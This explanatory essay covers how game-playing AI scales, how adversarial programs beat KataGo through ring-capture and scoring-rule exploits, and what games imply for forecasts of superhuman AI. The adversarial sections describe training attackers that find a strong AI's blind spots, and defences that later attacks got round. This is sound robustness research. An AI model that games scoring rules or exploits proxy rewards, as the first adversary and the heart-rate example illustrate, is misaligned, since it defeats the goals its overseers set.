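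In this idealised game the frequencies fall in steps, one for each turn. When Neumann and Gros simulated random play under the real rules of Connect Four and Pentago, the steps blurred into a nearly smooth curve. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in human chess and Go openings, and in Go a single exponent fitted both amateur games and major tournaments. Programs that learned without human games also show the pattern, so it probably comes from the game tree rather than from players' tastes.

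Rare positions together make up much of what a program encounters. With an exponent of 1, the positions ranked from 1,000 to 10,000 account for about as many visits as those ranked from 100 to 1,000, and so on down the list. With an exponent of 0.8, each tenfold range accounts for 1.6 times as many visits as the one before.

The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days played 29 million games against itself. If both sides had chosen at random from 250 moves per turn, those games would have reached each of the 15.6 million positions after three moves about twice on average, but fewer than 1% of the 3.9 billion positions after four. A real program plays a few moves far more often than the rest, so it explores some lines much more deeply and the alternatives even less.

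### Common positions come first

Neumann and Gros compare their results with the quantisation model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed to explain why language models improve predictably with size. In this model, a network learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often, and each skill takes up a fixed amount of its capacity.

Suppose a game has a trillion positions, the exponent is 1, and the network memorises positions one by one without generalising. If it has room for the million most common positions, those will make up about half of the positions that come up in play. Each tenfold increase in the network's size adds 8 percentage points. In a game with 10^170 positions, the same increase would add only about 0.6 points. A Go network that learned this way would hardly improve as it grew, so most of the strength of Go programs must come from generalisation.

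The experiments support part of this model. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared the networks' predicted results with the true ones from a solver. Errors were smallest on the most common positions and tended to grow as positions became rarer, and larger networks came closer to the true values. But the errors grew gradually, whereas the model predicts a sudden jump at the first position the network lacks the capacity to learn. A likely reason is that learning one position also helps with similar ones.

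The networks were also more accurate on positions that are harder to solve. Common positions tend to come early in the game, when more continuations are possible, and the solver needed much more time for them than for rare ones. In Connect Four, search can therefore make up for some of the network's weakness, because the positions it evaluates least accurately are often quick to search.

How often positions come up also seems to affect how much strength a program gains from a larger network. Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the trained Connect Four programs chose among moves, which changed how often each position came up. The exponent relating strength to network size changed along with the frequency exponent, even in a range where the programs remained just as likely to play a correct move. The relationship between the two exponents was not the straight line that the quantisation model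 predicts, and Neumann and Gros say the link between frequencies and Elo ratings is not yet fully explained.

### When larger networks play worse

In Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell. The networks had not reached perfect play, because Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros think the structure of checkers and Oware causes this. In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so the game tree widens and then narrows, and many games pass through the same late positions. Two kings, for example, can stand on a checkers board in only 992 ways. In Oware, the hundred most common positions all come from openings, but beyond about rank 164, more than 80% come from nearly finished games.

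The larger Oware networks predicted these late positions better than smaller networks did, but they predicted openings worse. The loss matters more than the gain, because even a poorly guided search can work out a nearly finished game. During the largest network's self-play training, its error on early positions fell and then rose again, while its error on late positions kept falling.

Neumann and Gros suggest that changing training targets cause the forgetting. As the players improve, the usual result from an opening position changes, so the network has to relearn it. The result from a nearly finished game stays the same. Other research has found that changing targets can leave parts of a network inactive. A large network that has used most of its capacity for late positions may then get stuck, because relearning the openings would at first increase its total error.

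This explanation is still a hypothesis. Removing all late turns from the training data does not solve the problem, and the pattern is less clear in checkers than in Oware. The analysis also leaves out the majority of positions, which occurred only once. The networks had just three hidden layers, and all four games are far smaller than Go. Games of Go and chess usually end with many more pieces on the board, so there is no particular reason to expect larger networks to play worse there.

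### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

A network's errors on training positions don't show how it handles positions that self-play never produces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched for such positions by training a second program, an adversary, to beat KataGo.

The adversary started with random weights and learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it predicted the reply with KataGo's network instead of its own. At first it would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it started against early versions that did not search. As it began to win, the team moved it on to later versions and longer searches.

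The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor rules, and then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

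Training against the repaired KataGo produced a second adversary with a very different method. Its training took 14% as much compute as KataGo's, and it also beat the unrepaired version. The adversary used 600 searches per move throughout.

| KataGo's searches per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

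The team estimates that KataGo with 4,096 searches is already much stronger than the best humans. The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, but it is a poor player in general and loses to human amateurs. These results are a clear example of non-transitivity.

### Rings of stones

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of connected stones in a ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then fills the empty points next to the ring and captures the whole group, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

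Human players can learn the adversary's method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 searches per move. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Fine Art and Sai.

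The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, though it had never trained against either and was still predicting the replies KataGo would make. The weakness is therefore not limited to KataGo.

Roughly the last three-quarters of KataGo's self-play training made it stronger without removing one of its weaknesses. An attack that worked against the latest network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, when neither network used search.

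One likely reason is that both sides in self-play have the same blind spot. If neither player recognises that a ring is in danger, the attacker has no reason to go after it, nor the defender to protect it. The games then rarely produce the surprising result that the network could learn from.

The ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently.

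### Attempts to repair the weakness

David Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022, starting about one self-play game in 1,000 from a position where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, a KataGo network without search won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the adversary project's website.

That success lasted until the adversary received more training. It then won 47% of its games against the same network when KataGo used 4,096 searches per move, and 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but built them near the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

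*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had received more than twice as much training on such positions. It also tested two others: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Each test involved training new adversaries against the defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Program's searches per move | Attacker's wins |
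|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rings with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long rings | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Rings in crowded positions | 65,536 | 78% |

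The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently expecting to capture one stone in return. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that had looked dead. The mistake is hard to explain, because KataGo trained with superko and its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. Longer searches protect against this attack better than against rings.

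For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With 256 searches, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time, but rarely every time. The next adversary usually found another kind of ring that worked. To a human, the differences between these rings look minor, and all of them are about equally easy to defend against.

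The defences made attacks harder but not impossible. The final adversary used only 26% as much training compute as the program it attacked. The attack with long rings used less than 5%, but it won only 4% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 searches.

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo's convolutional network might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails for large groups. The basic operations of a convolutional network combine information from neighbouring points. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one. With 32,768 searches, it reached roughly the level of the best humans, but it still lost to rings, even though it had trained only on its own games.

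This is good evidence that convolution alone does not cause the weakness, although a deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since all the vulnerable programs share it. They did not test another training method, so their evidence is indirect.

KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks play much better at almost the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is a user's general impression, and better play in ordinary fights doesn't show that the networks handle rings correctly.

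Programs have examined the positions in KataGo's 9×9 opening books much more thoroughly. These books are large databases of opening moves with the program's evaluations. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most lines previously rated as draws were still rated as draws in the new version, but the evaluations of some other variations changed a lot. This fits the idea that programs settle the main lines first. Stable evaluations can still be wrong, though, because a new version may repeat the old one's errors.

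### How much does a rare weakness matter?

These positions hardly ever arise in ordinary games. People used KataGo for about three years, apparently without anyone noticing the problem, and it had little effect on the program's results against normal opponents. The weakness may never matter to someone who analyses games with KataGo or to a professional who plays it with a handicap.

Perfect play must work against the best possible opponent, who can steer the game towards positions the program handles badly. KataGo won only 27 of the 1,000 games it played with 4,096 searches. If it had the theoretically winning colour in half of them, it lost at least 94% of the games a perfect player would have won. So even a program that beats every human without a handicap can be very far from perfect play in this sense.

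Running more searches per move helps the program, but slowly. Between 4,096 and 10 million searches, the adversary's odds of winning fell from about 36:1 to about 2.6:1, a drop of a little more than half for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the program would need about 10^14 searches per move to reduce the adversary's wins to 1%. Ten million searches already take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, so 10^14 would take over a thousand years. This estimate is rough, because the result at 10 million rests on only 50 games, and the odds might fall faster once the search is deep enough to detect the capture in time. It also assumes that the adversary does not adapt to the longer searches.

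An Elo rating can't show this weakness, because it measures a player's average strength against the opponents it meets. Game theorists measure worst-case strength by exploitability, which is how much more the most effective opponent scores against a player than it would against a perfect player. In a match with alternating colours and no draws, nobody can score more than 50% against a perfect player. The adversary scored 97.3% against KataGo with 4,096 searches, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. With 10 million searches, it is at least 22 points. The true figures could be higher, since a better adversary may exist.

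A program's rating and its resistance to exploitation can change separately. If KataGo stopped misjudging rings, it would gain almost nothing on a rating list where no opponent attacks them. It could also gain hundreds of Elo points and remain just as easy to exploit. Wu kept the share of ring positions in training small partly to preserve KataGo's normal strength, but in principle fixing the weakness doesn't conflict with playing well, because a perfect player wouldn't misjudge rings.

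### The spinning top

Theorists at DeepMind had given a reason to expect fewer weaknesses of this kind in very strong programs. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the possible strategies in a game to a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play at the upper end and deliberate losing at the lower end.

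Go provably contains long circles of strategies in which each strategy beats the next. Suppose players A, B and C each use their first few moves to signal who they are. A resigns when it recognises B, B resigns when it recognises C, and C resigns when it recognises A. Two Go players can exchange at least 1,000 bits this way before either has lost the chance to win, so there is a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But these players lose games on purpose, so the circles in the proof are made up of weak strategies.

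A perfect player can't be part of a circle in which each player beats the next, because nobody outscores a perfect player. How quickly such circles shrink as play approaches perfection is an empirical question. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by running search programs with different settings. They found the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, set its members aside as a group, and repeated this with the rest. The largest groups were at middling strength. But they tested Go only on a 3×3 board, and they didn't train any players to exploit the others.

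*JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform, with the most non-transitivity at middle ratings. These records reflect how people normally play, so they could also miss a strategy that nobody has thought of.

If many styles of play at a given level beat one another in a cycle, a program that learns to beat only its latest version may rotate through those styles without getting stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues showed that a program is guaranteed to improve if it trains against a large enough variety of opponents, and that it needs fewer opponents at levels with fewer of these styles. If AlphaGo-style programs are already near the highest level of play, where few such styles remain, self-play with a single opponent may be enough.

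The KataGo results make that last assumption doubtful. In the simplest version of the model, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so all three must belong to the same layer. KataGo's great strength against humans therefore doesn't show that it is in the narrow part of the spinning top.

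This suggests that samples of ordinary players make the upper part of the spinning top look narrower than it is. It doesn't refute the spinning-top picture, which doesn't specify how strong a program must be before the top becomes narrow. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries when it used at least 16 searches, and each new adversary could usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Despite this apparent steady progress, a separately trained adversary still found another way to win.

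Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, since KataGo learns to resist any fixed attack with fairly little computation. Finding new attacks takes much more computation, 18 times as much as the defence in their nine rounds.

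## What can forecasters infer from games about ability beyond the human level?

Go programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. Some forecasters conclude from this that human ability is not a natural stopping point for artificial intelligence, in Go or elsewhere.

A program's strength depends on its network, its training and its search, and none of these is inherently tied to how well people play. Progress should slow near the human level only if the program learns by copying people, or if the best people are already close to the best possible result. AlphaGo Zero showed that a Go program doesn't need human games. How close people are to the best possible result varies by task.

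Chess has a long enough record to check for a slowdown, and it shows no sign of a barrier at the human level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page by a group that collects data for AI forecasting, programs started at about 800 Elo in 1957, passed the highest human rating in 2006 when they reached 2,902, and stood at 3,558 in July 2020. They gained about 43 points a year before passing the human level and 47 a year afterward. The comparison is rough because the 1957 figure comes from a graph without stated sources and the later ones come from a separate rating list.

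### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo

While AlphaGo was still playing Lee Sedol, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that human-level skill is a small and unremarkable region in the range of possible skill (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, 2016). He inferred that, at any given time, a program is likely to be either far weaker or far stronger than the best person.

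During the first game, Yudkowsky wrote that a 3–2 score would surprise him most, because DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance and it would be a coincidence if AlphaGo were about as good as Lee on that date. AlphaGo won 4–1, which fits his view but is only weak evidence for it, because two equally strong players would finish 4–1 or 5–0, with either player winning, in 37.5% of five-game matches.

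He also suggested that Lee was further behind than the professionals commenting on the match could see. AlphaGo plays to win by any margin, so a position could look even while Lee's chances shrank with every slight mistake. After AlphaGo made some strange moves and lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added that this at least partly invalidated his commentary. He now thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that programs might stay that way for longer than he had expected. Six years later, researchers discovered KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones, which supports his revised view.

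A program that beats every professional in ordinary games but loses to an amateur who knows a trick has not passed "the human level" in every sense. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines the assumption that all intelligences can be ranked on a single line with humans as the benchmark. Any graph of intelligence rising past the human level relies on this assumption, because its vertical axis is such a line.

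Yudkowsky expected even more room above human ability outside Go, because people know the rules of Go completely but understand much of the world poorly. His example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house but wouldn't recognise a diagram of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects heat. The example makes it plausible that there are better solutions than people can imagine. But people needed centuries of experiments to learn the physics behind air conditioners, whereas a Go program doesn't have to discover any rules.

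Yudkowsky returned to the subject after AlphaGo Zero appeared, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). "Foom" refers to a scenario in which a single AI system quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky had been arguing about it for years with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance as many companies built up a large stock of specialised knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected a few general insights into design to matter more.

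He thought AlphaGo Zero favoured his side, because it discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and overtook them in three days. He had mainly expected sudden gains from AI systems that improve their own design. Yet within two years, without self-improvement of this kind, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them. He conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

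Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, which also far outperform people at tasks in many fields. He thought a system that could do most jobs in the economy would have to combine a great many such tools, and that most of the work would be managing the resulting complexity. He argued that the sudden leaps a team can make in a single product average out into steady growth across an economy. He asked those who disagreed to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI program advance in larger and more general leaps.

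Yudkowsky and Hanson both accept that programs can far exceed people at a narrow task, as sorting programs did long before AlphaGo. AlphaGo extended this to a task that requires judgement people take decades to acquire. The two disagree about how much separate work each further task requires, and success at a single game is weak evidence on that question. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi with the same algorithm it used for Go, which supports Yudkowsky's view that less work is required. However, it still needed a new training run and an exact simulator for each game.

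Large language models are a better test of Hanson's views. A single model can write poems, solve physics problems and summarise contracts, which counts against his picture of AI as many specialised tools. But the models learned these abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, and Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge of this kind would matter.

### How long programs took to cross the human range

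AI Impacts also measured how long programs took to progress from human beginner level to the level of the best human. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) gives the figures for checkers, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives those for Go.

| Game | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
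| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |

The dates are uncertain. Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so the first Go date is based on informed guesses. For checkers, 1994 is when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw.

Grace's argument about Go starts from AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master. If Master would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, Zero would have beaten him more than half the time. This inference assumes that playing strength is transitive, but few people doubt the conclusion.

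Some other tasks took less time. According to AI Impacts (2020), programs took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. Programs that classify images took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

The answer also depends on the starting point. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives two shorter times for Go: twenty years from below the level of children to world champion, and six months from never having won a professional game. Yudkowsky wrote that programs were roughly as good as the best players for one week in January 2016, though he had no measurement to support this. In chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a home computer rated 1,631 in 1984 and finds that such machines had passed humans by 2005, which is 21 years instead of 49.

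These figures are consistent because they measure different periods. A champion who waits until programs start beating professionals has about six months' warning. The thirty-year figure is how long programs remain useful but worse than the best people.

The human range can look narrow or wide depending on the scale. Amateur Go ranks are roughly one handicap stone apart, so about 36 stones separate a beginner at 30 kyu, the lowest rank, from a strong amateur at 7 dan. KataGo's lead over Shin Jin-seo in 2026 was about two stones. Measured in stones, programs had to improve far more to reach the champion than they have improved since. If perfect play is only a few stones further, the human range covers most of the scale from beginner to perfection, whereas Yudkowsky describes it as a small region.

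AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* likewise argues that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it, but warns that most of its examples are board games, which may be exceptions. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, took programs' slow progress through the human range in chess and Go as a sign that general AI would need some time to get from a minimum-wage worker's level to an AI researcher's. A reader objected that chess champions differ from beginners in training as well as intelligence. The wide range in chess may therefore reflect practice more than differences in general ability.

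Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the range of human ability faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, but she estimated very roughly, from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling a person's brain size would add 300 points to their chess rating. This estimate is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates from small differences between people to a brain seven standard deviations above average.

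### Room above the best human, and its price

Arguments from Go often merge the claim that results better than the best human's are possible with the claim that a practical amount of computation can achieve them. Both claims are true of multiplying large numbers, and neither is true of predicting fair coin tosses. For perfect play on a 19×19 board, the first is true, but the second may well be false.

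Go programs have shown that both claims hold up to at least two handicap stones above the human champion, but not how much further they hold. Each equal gain in rating tends to require several times as much computation as the one before, so further improvement can become impractical long before programs reach any limit on how well they could play.

Better software can lower the price of reaching a given playing strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish and attributed 30 to 50% of the progress in computer chess over about a decade to faster hardware, and the rest to better programs. A forecaster who looks only at hardware prices would miss at least half of such progress. It's harder to predict whether people will keep finding ways to improve the software.

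In checkers, the best human may already have been close to the limit. ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* reports that Tinsley lost seven games in 45 years, out of many tens of thousands. Even if he played only 20,000, he lost about one game in 2,900.

A player's record against weaker opponents doesn't prove that he plays almost perfectly, because they may fail to punish his mistakes. Marion Tinsley's 1992 checkers match against the program Chinook was a harder test. He won four games, lost two and drew 33. If he would have drawn 95% of his games against a perfect player and lost the rest, his rating would have been only about 17 Elo points lower than that player's. But Chinook was not perfect in 1992, and a perfect opponent that set difficult problems might have beaten him more often. *Checkers Is Solved* also mentions that he occasionally made losing oversights.

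Human knowledge of checkers had larger gaps than Tinsley's results suggest. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, checkers masters believed for 97 years that White would always win from a certain position, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. A strong player can avoid many of the positions he misjudges, so he can have such gaps and still lose few games.

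A program that no longer loses can still get better at beating imperfect players. In a 1994 test match, the checkers program Chinook beat the official world champion, Derek Oldbury, in three games that it had already announced as draws. It made each draw as hard as possible to hold, and Oldbury eventually made mistakes. AI Impacts therefore treats the 2007 solution of checkers as the end of progress only if the goal is perfect play.

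Forecasters need evidence about the particular task to estimate how far the best human is from the limit. If they generalized from checkers alone, they might conclude that human champions are nearly perfect, whereas studying only Go might lead them to expect a large gap everywhere.

### Which tasks resemble Go?

Self-play works well in Go for four reasons. The rules are exact, so a program can compute the position that follows any move. Games are quick to simulate, and AlphaGo Zero played its 29 million at about eight a second. The rules also determine who won, regardless of anyone's opinion of the moves. Finally, a program that plays itself always has an opponent of matching strength. A beginner who played only against champions would lose every game and could hardly tell their better moves from their worse ones.

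Other tasks have these features to varying degrees.

| Task | Exact rules | Cheap trials | Certain result | Matching difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through self-play |
| Proving theorems in a formal language | Yes | Usually | Yes, for a completed proof | Needs problems of graded difficulty |
| Writing code that passes tests | Yes | Usually | Only for what the tests cover | Needs problems of graded difficulty |
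| Designing a stronger material | Known approximately | In simulation | After laboratory tests | Can start from simple goals |
| Improving someone's health | No | No | Slow and uncertain | Hard to control |

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, also works when some of these features are missing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list successes in poker, where players can't see one another's cards, and in Atari games and Rubik's cube, which have no opponent. An opponent therefore seems less important than a simulator and a clear measure of success. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these methods did not carry over from simulators to open-ended problems in the real world, where success is hard to define.

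Trials in the real world also take much longer. If each took a day, a single program would need almost 80,000 years for 29 million of them. A company whose program serves a million people could collect that many in a month, but the program's mistakes while learning might harm those people.

### Learning from experience instead of human judgement

David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI systems can overcome these obstacles. They argue that systems trained to imitate people can't discover much that people don't already know, and that the supply of useful human data is running out. They think future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years.

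Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. They write that rewards based on an expert's advance judgement usually impose "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Suppose an expert reads cake recipes and rewards the ones that look good. A program trained this way will never learn to prefer an excellent recipe that the expert would reject on paper. If people bake and eat the cakes instead, the program can be rewarded for a recipe that no expert would have chosen. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on such results "grounded", and they also suggest using measurements such as exam results, heart rates and the strength of a material.

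AlphaGo Zero supports this argument, since it surpassed a network of the same design that had learned from human games. But Silver and Sutton also describe AlphaZero's ability to improve with more computation as "potentially unlimited". That can't be literally true of Go, and nobody has tested the claim with far more computation than DeepMind used.

Grounded rewards also require someone to choose which measurements count as success, a problem that Go doesn't have. A person who wants to become fitter might choose a lower resting heart rate, but a drug can lower it without improving fitness. Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that combines several measurements and adjusts them according to the user's satisfaction. This would help with failures the user notices, but human judgement could again limit what the program learns when consequences appear years later or the user doesn't understand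 them.

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty because software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more with such software. In 2024, it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models learned to solve problems in ordinary mathematical language through rewards rather than worked examples.

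AlphaProof learned from about a thousand of its own proofs for every human one, which is good evidence that a program can learn from its own attempts outside games. It is much weaker evidence about ability beyond the human level. The Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, so a medal there puts a program well within the range of human mathematicians. Mathematical programs have also improved since 2024, so the medal is an outdated measure of what they can do.

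Mathematics also differs from Go in having no equivalent of perfect play. There is always a harder theorem, so there is certainly room above the best mathematician, but how much effort it would take to get there is an open question. Within a given formal system, some short statements have only enormously long proofs, which no amount of skill can shorten. Software can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving.

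### Evidence from other fields

The inference from Go would be stronger if programs in another field surpassed the best specialists and kept improving at a similar rate with each tenfold increase in computation. Success would have to be measured independently of human opinion. In mathematics, the measure could be formal proofs that settle many problems specialists had failed to solve after years of work. In medicine, it could be controlled trials in which patients did better with a program's treatment plans than with those of the best doctors, and later programs extended the lead.

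A plateau near the human level would weaken the inference from games, but only after researchers had ruled out other causes. A program that imitates experts may stop at their level, so researchers would have to try training it on results instead. If tenfold increases in computation still brought gains, the obstacle would be the cost of computation. The test could also be at fault, since even a perfect program will score only about 95% if 5% of the answers in the key are wrong.

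If none of these explained the plateau, the experts might be close to the limit, as Tinsley probably was. If programs built on very different principles and trained without human examples settled on the same answers as the experts, that would be a further sign.

Evidence of this kind from one field would not answer Hanson's objection, because people might still have to build a new simulator and a new measure of success for every task. The best evidence against him would be a single system that surpassed specialists in many fields, including some for which nobody had prepared a training environment. If each field needed years of separate work, forecasters would have to argue for superhuman ability one field at a time.
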